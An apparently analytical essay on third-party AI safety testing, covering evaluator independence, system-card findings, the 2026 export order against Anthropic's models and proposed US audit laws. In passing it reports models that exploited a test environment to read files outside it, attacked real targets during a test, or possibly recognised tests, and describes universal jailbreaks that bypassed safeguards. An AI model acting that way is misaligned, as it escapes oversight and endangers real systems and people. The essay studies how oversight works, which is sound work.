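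Evaluators could settle part of the argument about their independence by publishing more about themselves. Those who follow AEF-1 already disclose conflicts of interest. Government institutes could publish a similar statement, including which officials can block a report and how often they have done so. Publishing the number of blocked reports would reveal no dangerous details, and it would have answered most of the questions about CAISI's June order.

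Repeat tests can show whether an evaluator's ties to a developer affect its scores, which disclosing those ties can't do. A second evaluator with no ties to the developer could test the same model and compare results. A single disagreement would be weak evidence that the ties affected the scores, since the two evaluators' test harnesses might differ.

Suppose the gap between two evaluators' scores has a standard deviation of 5 points across models, and the first evaluator gives its funders' models an extra 3 points. Researchers would need about 44 models from funders and 44 from other developers to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Ranking sites test enough models for such a study. Government institutes and private assessors usually don't, so they also need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

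Under accreditation, an outside body would check an evaluator's staff, methods and security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set the requirements for testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. In the US, the Great American AI Act would have the national testing center license private auditors. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

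A license can keep out incompetent or careless evaluators, but it can't guarantee that a particular score is right. Expensive requirements could drive out small firms and leave developers with even fewer evaluators to choose from. If UK AISI helped write the requirements, someone else would have to check whether UK AISI met them, including the rules for keeping agents away from real people's systems.

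## Whether results change what developers and governments do

Even an independent, careful evaluator achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Developers act on some of them, most clearly when an evaluator shows them a way around a model's safeguards. Test results have much more rarely decided whether or when a model was released, and the two biggest release disputes of 2026 are hard to trace to any test.

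### Faults that developers fixed

In September 2025, OpenAI gave one of the most specific accounts of changes made after government testing. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a way of misleading the agent, CAISI's testers could take over a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI changed its software or retrained filters in response to some of them.

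Anthropic published a similar account that month. According to the summary in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), government researchers received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

These accounts are fairly good evidence that outside tests improve products, since a developer has little reason to invent an embarrassing fault. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because developers choose which findings to describe. In a May 2026 announcement, NIST credited CAISI's agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gave no example from the more than 40 evaluations the center had completed.

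Developers can also fix each flaw that testers find without preventing similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its July release, describes several rounds of safeguard testing by UK AISI. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

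OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. The company had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark despite the safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The two results are compatible because the 0% refers to a single attack. UK AISI's testers also had help that a criminal wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its filters. Even so, a reader who saw only the 0% would have had far too much confidence in the safeguards, which is probably the best argument in the document for outside testing.

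OpenAI released the model anyway. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will fail or get caught. But some of UK AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long agent tasks, which weakens that argument. OpenAI has other protections, such as banning accounts, but the public can't easily judge whether they are enough.

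### What outside evaluators changed in one system card

The GPT-5.6 card names five outside evaluators and mentions four unnamed private red-teaming firms. The table compares their findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, with the changes OpenAI reports.

| Evaluator | Main finding | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Record scores on several expert biology tests, and substantial help for some users | None |
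| Irregular, a security company | Cyber ability equal to or slightly above GPT-5.5's | None |
| METR | No robust time horizon, but the model would not fully automate AI research | None |
| Apollo Research | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with earlier models | None |
| UK AISI, capability and behaviour | "The Last Ones" completed in 7 of 10 attempts, and no confirmed sabotage of safety research | None |
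| UK AISI, safeguards | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks |
| Four private firms | Weaknesses in the safeguards | OpenAI addressed all of them before launch |

All the reported changes followed attacks on safeguards, partly because a jailbreak gives engineers something specific to fix, whereas a high biology score doesn't. OpenAI had also already decided to treat the model as "High" risk in biology and cybersecurity, which requires extra safeguards, so the results of outside capability tests mostly confirmed its decision.

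Confirmation has some value, because a contrary result might have changed the decision. But OpenAI doesn't specify in the card what result from UK AISI or SecureBio would have changed it, though it does give such thresholds for several tests it runs itself.

One of those thresholds is for a set of virology questions supplied by an outside organization, SecureBio, which reported that 36 experts averaged 22.1% on them. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. Sol or at least one of its sister models also exceeded the threshold on two of OpenAI's three other tests of laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI took this as a reason to treat the whole family as High. SecureBio's questions therefore helped determine how strong the safeguards had to be, although OpenAI chose the threshold and ran the test.

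Anthropic has also used outside results to support its own risk judgements. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was well below its engineers' ability at AI research, and noted that METR's testing was consistent with this. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it for transparency.

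System cards can omit outside tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card lists CAISI's biology and cyber evaluations in its contents. CAISI also tested GPT-5.6, but that model's card has no section on CAISI. The June order that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments may explain the difference.

### When developers hold a model back

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, and Anthropic then trained the model further. This is still one of the clearest cases of an outside test preceding a change to an unreleased model, but it doesn't prove that the test caused the change, because Anthropic might have kept training that version anyway.

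In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the large increase in its capabilities, and gave it only to partners working on cyber defence. Outsiders had also tested the model, but Anthropic didn't attribute the decision to an outside recommendation.

Evaluators also have less influence if they get a model late. In September, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This may be because the White House asked developers that month to wait for US reviews. UK AISI could still find faults after release, but Anthropic would then have to fix them while customers were using the model.

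UK AISI's earlier work may have influenced Mythos 5.1. After the institute reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during a test, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these rates don't predict behaviour in normal use, and the newer model may just have been better at recognising a test.

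### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected cyber defenders. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

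In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter ordering it to suspend foreigners' access to two models gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

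Both grounds depend on treating the use of a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is doubtful. Giving a foreigner in the US controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export.

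The mere possibility of distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, is a weak basis for calling every answer an export. The government could cite it in reply, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of it, but export rules treat ordinary software differently from its source code even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from one to the other. The worldwide scope is also hard to justify, since a concern about Chinese military intelligence doesn't obviously apply to a Canadian law firm. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

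#### The evidence

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It adds that every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code.

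Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic is right, the report was good evidence of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but poor evidence that it gave attackers anything new. The government may have had other evidence, but it hasn't published any.

Officials and journalists disagree about how much CAISI's tests influenced the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

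Transformer gives a different account. CAISI apparently tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the outcome depended on presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competing for influence, and CAISI's work seems to have had little effect. Kessler's testimony shows only that the department had a technical assessment available. To show that the assessment affected the decision, the department would have to release it or explain which finding justified the order.

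#### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

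Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique in the Amazon report and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 63% estimate probably overstates the danger, because Anthropic can detect repeated attempts and says the answers that get through may lack useful detail. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

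According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the test is unpublished. If CAISI had reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, the order went against the department's own experts. If it tested them only afterwards, its work may have helped to end the restrictions. Publishing the date of the test would show which happened.

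The episode improved one safeguard, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power, and staff to help with tests. But the trigger was a report from researchers at another company, and the pressure came from an export order, so the episode doesn't show that a government evaluation changed the product.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI started a limited preview on 26 June and released the model to everyone on 9 July.

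Outside tests partly support that description. In UK AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the whole attack in 7 of 10 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 6 of 10. OpenAI gives 2 of 10 for its previous model, GPT-5.5, although UK AISI had earlier reported 3. Even with the lower figure, two equally capable models would differ this much about 7% of the time. Irregular found a smaller advance. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws, while GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 (5.4%). That difference has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero. An official could reasonably have called the model a large step or a small one, depending on which test they trusted.

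CAISI was more visibly involved this time. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI ran additional tests and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source called the result a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

The denial accurately describes the executive order, but it doesn't fit well with other reports. Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model without prior approval, according to sources in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. The call came within two weeks of Anthropic having to switch off its best models, so OpenAI could easily have treated a request as an instruction.

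We can infer little about the tests from the timing of the release. In his memo of 25 June, Altman already hoped for a general release "a couple of weeks later", and it came exactly two weeks later. CAISI may have found nothing serious enough to extend the delay, or the two sides may have settled the date before CAISI finished testing.

Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the changes, though he had reason to flatter officials who could delay OpenAI's next model. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they fixed serious faults or were minor concessions.

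The delay probably made the release somewhat safer. The four private red-teaming firms got access on 3 June and tested for more than a month, so some of their testing took place during the limited preview. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on 26 June, it would have had to fix the problems found after that date while the public was using the model.

### Capability or politics

Supporters of government testing can point out that officials restricted models from two rival companies within two weeks, and that both models were unusually good at cyberattacks. This is more consistent with a policy based on capability than with a simple campaign against Anthropic, although the administration was known to be hostile to the company.

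The government treated the two companies very differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could keep serving selected partners, while Anthropic received a legal order after its launch, with no published finding and no workable way to comply except by switching the models off. Officials took no action against GPT-5.5 or other models, although Anthropic says those models could do everything described in the Amazon report. If a test had set the standard, the government should have applied it to those models too, or explained why Fable 5 was different.

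I think concern about capability determined which models got attention, while politics and commercial pressure had much more influence on what officials then did. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. That is evidence that politics influenced how the restriction ended as well as how it began. The new filter may also have played a role, since it gave officials a technical reason to back down.

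### Federal buyers

Government tests could also affect which AI models agencies buy. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole federal government and runs USAi, a secure platform on which agencies can try AI models. In March 2026, GSA agreed to work with CAISI on evaluation for the platform (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). They plan to produce guidelines for assessing a model before an agency adopts it and tools for measuring how well it performs afterwards.

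GSA says CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The two agencies will write checklists that other agencies can use for their own missions. This should save money, because agencies with similar needs won't each have to design a test.

Choosing which model to buy is a sensible use of evaluation because a buyer can act on the result of a small test. Suppose an agency wants a model to draft replies to letters about benefits. One model leads the public rankings, but another makes fewer mistakes on 300 of the agency's old letters and costs half as much. The agency can choose the cheaper model without deciding whether either is dangerous, and it can switch later if the model's work gets worse.

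The announcements describe plans, and neither sets a minimum score or gives an example of a purchase that a test changed. Staff could easily treat evaluation as paperwork to complete after choosing a supplier for its price or because they already use its software. GSA could check this with little effort by asking agencies to record which model they prefer before testing and which they buy afterwards. If testing never changed their choice, the agencies would have little reason to keep paying for it.

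### Scores as publicity and as arguments about China

Developers also use outside tests to defend or promote their products. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it cited thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. This was relevant evidence, but whether testers find a jailbreak depends on their time and access. Anthropic acknowledged that someone would probably find one eventually.

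OpenAI presented its results selectively. The GPT-5.6 card opens with a list of the six most important things to know about the model, including that its safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release. The list doesn't mention that UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but it does so late in a very long document, so a buyer or journalist who reads only the introduction would miss it.

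Officials also use scores to support their arguments. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits of CAISI's agreements. One example is CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the American frontier. People who want tighter controls can use it to argue that the US has a lead worth protecting, while people who want fewer controls can argue that slowing American companies would waste that lead. The estimate can't settle their disagreement about what the government should do.

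The June episode had the same ambiguity. Lutnick restricted the models under a law aimed partly at Chinese military intelligence, then presented their return as support for American leadership in AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A test could have helped to answer the narrower question of what a foreign user could do with Fable 5 that they couldn't do with a model they already had. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 addressed that question for the Amazon report, and the government has not published a reply.

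### A public log of findings and responses

A better record could show how often testing matters. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for much of that information six days after the order. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the organisations that took part. They also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to change for the restrictions to end.

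Evaluators and developers could answer such questions routinely in a public log, with an entry for each important finding:

- the model version, the evaluator and the date of the finding;
- how serious the evaluator considered it, and what the evaluator recommended;
- what the developer changed, and whether the evaluator tested the change;
- whether anyone delayed or restricted the model, who decided, and for what reason.

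The evaluator would have to record its recommendation before anyone made a decision. Suppose the log covered 40 models, and evaluators had advised holding back 10 of them. If developers or officials held back 8 of those 10 and only 3 of the other 30, the recommendations would seem to matter. If they held back 3 of the 10 and 8 of the 30, the rates would be nearly equal, at 30% and 27%, and the decisions would depend on something else. Few frontier models are released each year, so collecting enough cases would take time, but even a handful of entries that gave reasons would be more informative than the competing accounts of June 2026.

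Judging whether outside testing led to a fix requires a different comparison, because the developer might have found the same fault itself. The developer could record whether its staff already knew about each fault when the outside report arrived. Outside testing would be mostly a check on the developer's honesty if staff usually knew, but if they usually didn't, it would be finding faults the developer had missed, as UK AISI apparently did with GPT-5.6.

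A log would also create bad incentives if people judged evaluators by the number of entries, since minor faults are easier to find than serious ones. The log therefore needs a common scale of severity. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic would presumably give the Amazon report a low score for what it adds to existing tools. With such a scale, the Commerce Department could have disagreed with that score, but it would have had to explain why.

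Developers should not score findings about their own models, even if they help design the scale. Each entry could be published after the developer has fixed the fault. Security researchers already publish many software flaws this way, and NIST runs a public database of them. UK AISI could start with findings that developers have already disclosed in their system cards. This would need no new law and would reveal nothing new to attackers.

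## What legal compulsion adds to voluntary testing

The developer with the worst findings has the strongest reason to stay out of a voluntary log, and only a law can force it to take part. Compulsion also changes who can start a test and what happens after a bad result, but it does much less to improve the test itself.

### Three arrangements compared

The table compares NIST's open testing programme (AITE), an access agreement between a developer and CAISI, and a European Commission evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act.

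| Question | AITE | CAISSI agreement | Article 92 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the test? | The developer | The developer and the center together | The Commission |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine |
| Who chooses the criteria? | NIST and the data provider | Mostly the center | The Commission, within the duties in the Act |
| What access does the tester get? | A copy of the model | Whatever the developer agrees to, often with safeguards reduced | Whatever the purpose justifies, up to weights and source code |
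| Who sees the result? | Everyone | The developer and officials, and sometimes the public | The Commission and the developer, and rarely the public |
| What follows a bad result? | A poor place on the leaderboard | Advice to the developer | A request to fix, restrict or recall the model, and a fine for a breach |
| Who is liable for later harm? | The developer, under ordinary law | The developer, under ordinary law | The developer, under ordinary law and the Act |

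AITE is the easiest of the three to avoid, but it is the only one that always publishes the result. People who want compulsory testing mainly for openness would therefore also need a rule requiring publication.

A voluntary scheme can also give developers fewer protections than a law. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The European Commission, by contrast, has to state its reasons and a deadline when it requests access to a model. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the order, no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

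### One bad result under each arrangement

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a coding model in four weeks. A tester finds a universal jailbreak within a day and uses it to get the model to complete 30 of 50 harmful cyber tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for the completion rate is 46% to 72%, so the safeguards are poor even at the low end.

AITE would not detect the problem, because its first three tests cover only images. Even if it had a suitable dataset, a developer that had already found the jailbreak could decline to take part, and one that did take part could still release the model on schedule after a bad score.

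Under a CAISSI agreement, the center's staff could find the jailbreak before release, explain it to the developer's engineers and test the fix. OpenAI fixed the two flaws the center found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so four weeks might be plenty of time to fix this jailbreak, though similar ones could remain. The developer could also release the model unchanged without telling anyone, and CAISSI couldn't stop it. Other officials might, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but a developer can't tell from its agreement when they would.

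The Commission would usually start with the developer's documents, so its experts might not find the same jailbreak until months after release. It could then request a fix and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. The US agreement would probably work faster if the developer cooperated, but only the Commission could force an uncooperative developer to act.

The threat of a fine doesn't always deter a company from refusing. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company sees a 30% chance of the maximum fine and otherwise expects none, its expected fine is €180 million. It might refuse rather than hand over evidence that would cost it €500 million in sales. Refusing is less attractive if the Commission can restrict the model anyway, because the company would then lose the sales and also pay the fine.

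None of the three arrangements makes the tester responsible if a criminal later uses the jailbreak. But a written warning could help a victim show that the developer knew about the fault, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to avoid voluntary tests. A legal duty to test would expose every developer to this risk equally.

### Voluntary steps with legal weight

Many arrangements fall between these examples. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta, the best-known developer outside the Code, can therefore still choose another method, but it will probably spend more time proving that the method works.

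Researchers have also tried to fit benchmarks to the law. In 2024, a team from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a free set of tests based on the AI Act. They translated the Act's broad principles into technical requirements and matched those to existing benchmarks. When they tested 12 language models, they found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. A developer can use such a suite to look for problems before a regulator does, but a good score doesn't prove compliance. COMPL-AI's tests of resistance to cyberattack, for example, check whether hostile text can override a model's instructions, so the imagined coding model could pass them and still help someone attack a hospital.

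Singapore uses crosswalks, tables that match one framework's requirements to another's. In 2023, IMDA and NIST published one between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. A company that has documented its testing for one framework can reuse much of the paperwork for the other. This saves money, especially for small companies that sell in several countries. But a crosswalk matches only topics, so two frameworks can both include robustness tests but require very different amounts of evidence.

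### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government has also put dates on a voluntary pledge. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

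1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

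Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The companies and the administration agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date applies to the auditors' work itself.

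The accord's dates make it easier to check than most earlier pledges, since journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But a company could meet that deadline by signing a very small contract. The published terms don't specify what the auditor may see, which criteria it should use or whether anyone outside the company will read its report. In the imagined case, the auditor could tell the board committee about the jailbreak, but if the committee released the model anyway, customers might never find out.

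The auditors may become more important because a company could ask the same firm to do the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

### How well voluntary promises have held up

The accord follows similar pledges. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally, partly with independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Apple signed a year later, joining 15 other companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The table shows which of the largest American developers joined each of four voluntary arrangements.

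| Developer | 2023–24 White House commitments | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | EU Code of Practice | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |

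Participation is fairly high, since every company in the table joined at least two of the four pledges. But only three joined all four, so a buyer can't assume that a company that signed one also accepted the others. The table omits Chinese developers because none took part in the US arrangements, although their open-weight models are available almost everywhere.

Companies also don't always fulfill their voluntary commitments on time or in full. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, when people were already using the model. xAI promised a final version of its safety framework by May 2025 and published it in August. In September 2026, Anthropic left UK AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Nobody keeps a full record of the promises that companies kept, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these cases.

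Governments have been unreliable too. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 outlasted that legal duty, although the center later renegotiated them. A duty in an act of Congress would be harder to remove than one in an executive order.

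### Speed and trust against refusal

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that methods change faster than laws. If a 2024 law had required SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in early 2026, developers might still have to run it, and some would treat passing it as proof that they had done enough. The EU avoids this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without naming any, but developers and officials can disagree about what counts as state of the art, and a court may have to decide.

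They also argue that companies give deeper access to evaluators they trust. CAISI's partners have often supplied models with reduced safeguards, and METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic's offices. An engineer who expects help will probably explain a weakness more freely than one who expects the answer to appear in a legal case. The Commission has the legal power to demand even more, but it hadn't used that power by early December, so nobody knows how much useful information it will produce. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission after the summer's incidents were not enough, which is some evidence that companies share less voluntarily when the subject is embarrassing.

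Supporters of compulsory testing argue that the developers who refuse voluntary tests are the most important ones to test, and that commercial pressure and selective disclosure weaken even the tests that developers accept.

The case for compulsion depends on two disputed questions: how risky the developers who refuse voluntary testing are, and how much access suffers when a law requires it. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, each has one serious fault and eight agree to voluntary testing. Access is good, so testers find 90% of the faults at those eight, or 7.2. Compulsory testing covers all ten developers but finds only 70% of the faults, because staff volunteer less information. That is 7 faults, slightly fewer than voluntary testing finds. If the two refusers have three faults each, the total rises to 14. Voluntary testing still finds 7.2 of them (51%), while compulsory testing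 finds 9.8 (70%).

Developers might also welcome a mandatory testing law with published criteria and a right of reply, because it would limit what officials can demand as well as what developers can refuse. American officials restricted Fable 5 without publishing a finding, and they pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 even though the executive order made reviews voluntary.

### The bills in Congress

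The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law. Transformer describes the bill as mostly letting the center continue its current work, so developers could still refuse a test. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on trends in autonomous AI research. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, withdrew an amendment that would have raised the center's authorized funding to $100 million. The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill.

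The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would go much further. It would authorize $300 million for the center over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and require large developers to hire licensed auditors. Many Democrats objected that it would override state AI laws, and by July it had little chance of passing in this Congress.

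Obernolte and Trahan then moved its frontier AI provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has two levels of audit. Large developers would hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework was good enough. This second audit would address the main weakness of the state laws, which is that a developer can comply by following an undemanding framework.

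The licensed auditor would report at least every six months and could examine models that the developer uses only internally. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit unwelcome findings first. The report would have to describe any important limits the developer placed on the auditor's access. A developer that broke the bill's transparency rules, for example by publishing a report late, could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

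The standard the auditor would apply is harder to use. A developer's safeguards would have to be good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model's benefits were worth $10 billion and the worst incident would cost $1 trillion, the highest acceptable chance of that incident would be 1%. An auditor would need about 300 realistic trials without an incident to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, and real attackers may behave quite differently from simulated ones, so two competent auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

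An auditor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This gives auditors a good reason to be strict, but also to list every minor weakness so that they can't be blamed later. Auditors could also be sued. The earlier draft made them immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Without some protection, a 1-in-1,000 chance of having to pay $1 billion would cost an auditor $1 million on average, about as much as the fee for a second-level audit. With full immunity, however, the threat of losing the license would be the main check on careless work.

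AVERI, which wants stronger audits, supports the bill. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Industry critics had objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to take part in tests run by the Department of Energy. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

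Even if the FRONTIER Act passed quickly, the first compulsory assessments might not begin until mid-2028. If it became law in January 2027 and officials used the full 180 days to write the rules, they could license the first auditor around July. Very large developers would then have another year to hire one. By then, developers would probably have released several new generations of models.

### What evidence would settle it

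The EU and the US have created a useful natural comparison, because many of the same developers now face compulsory powers in one and voluntary agreements in the other. CAISSI and the AI Office could record the same facts for each model they both test:

- how many days of access the evaluators had, and whether they could test without safeguards;
- what they asked for and didn't get;
- how many serious faults they found, and how many the developer fixed within 30 days;
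- whether the evaluators tested the repairs.

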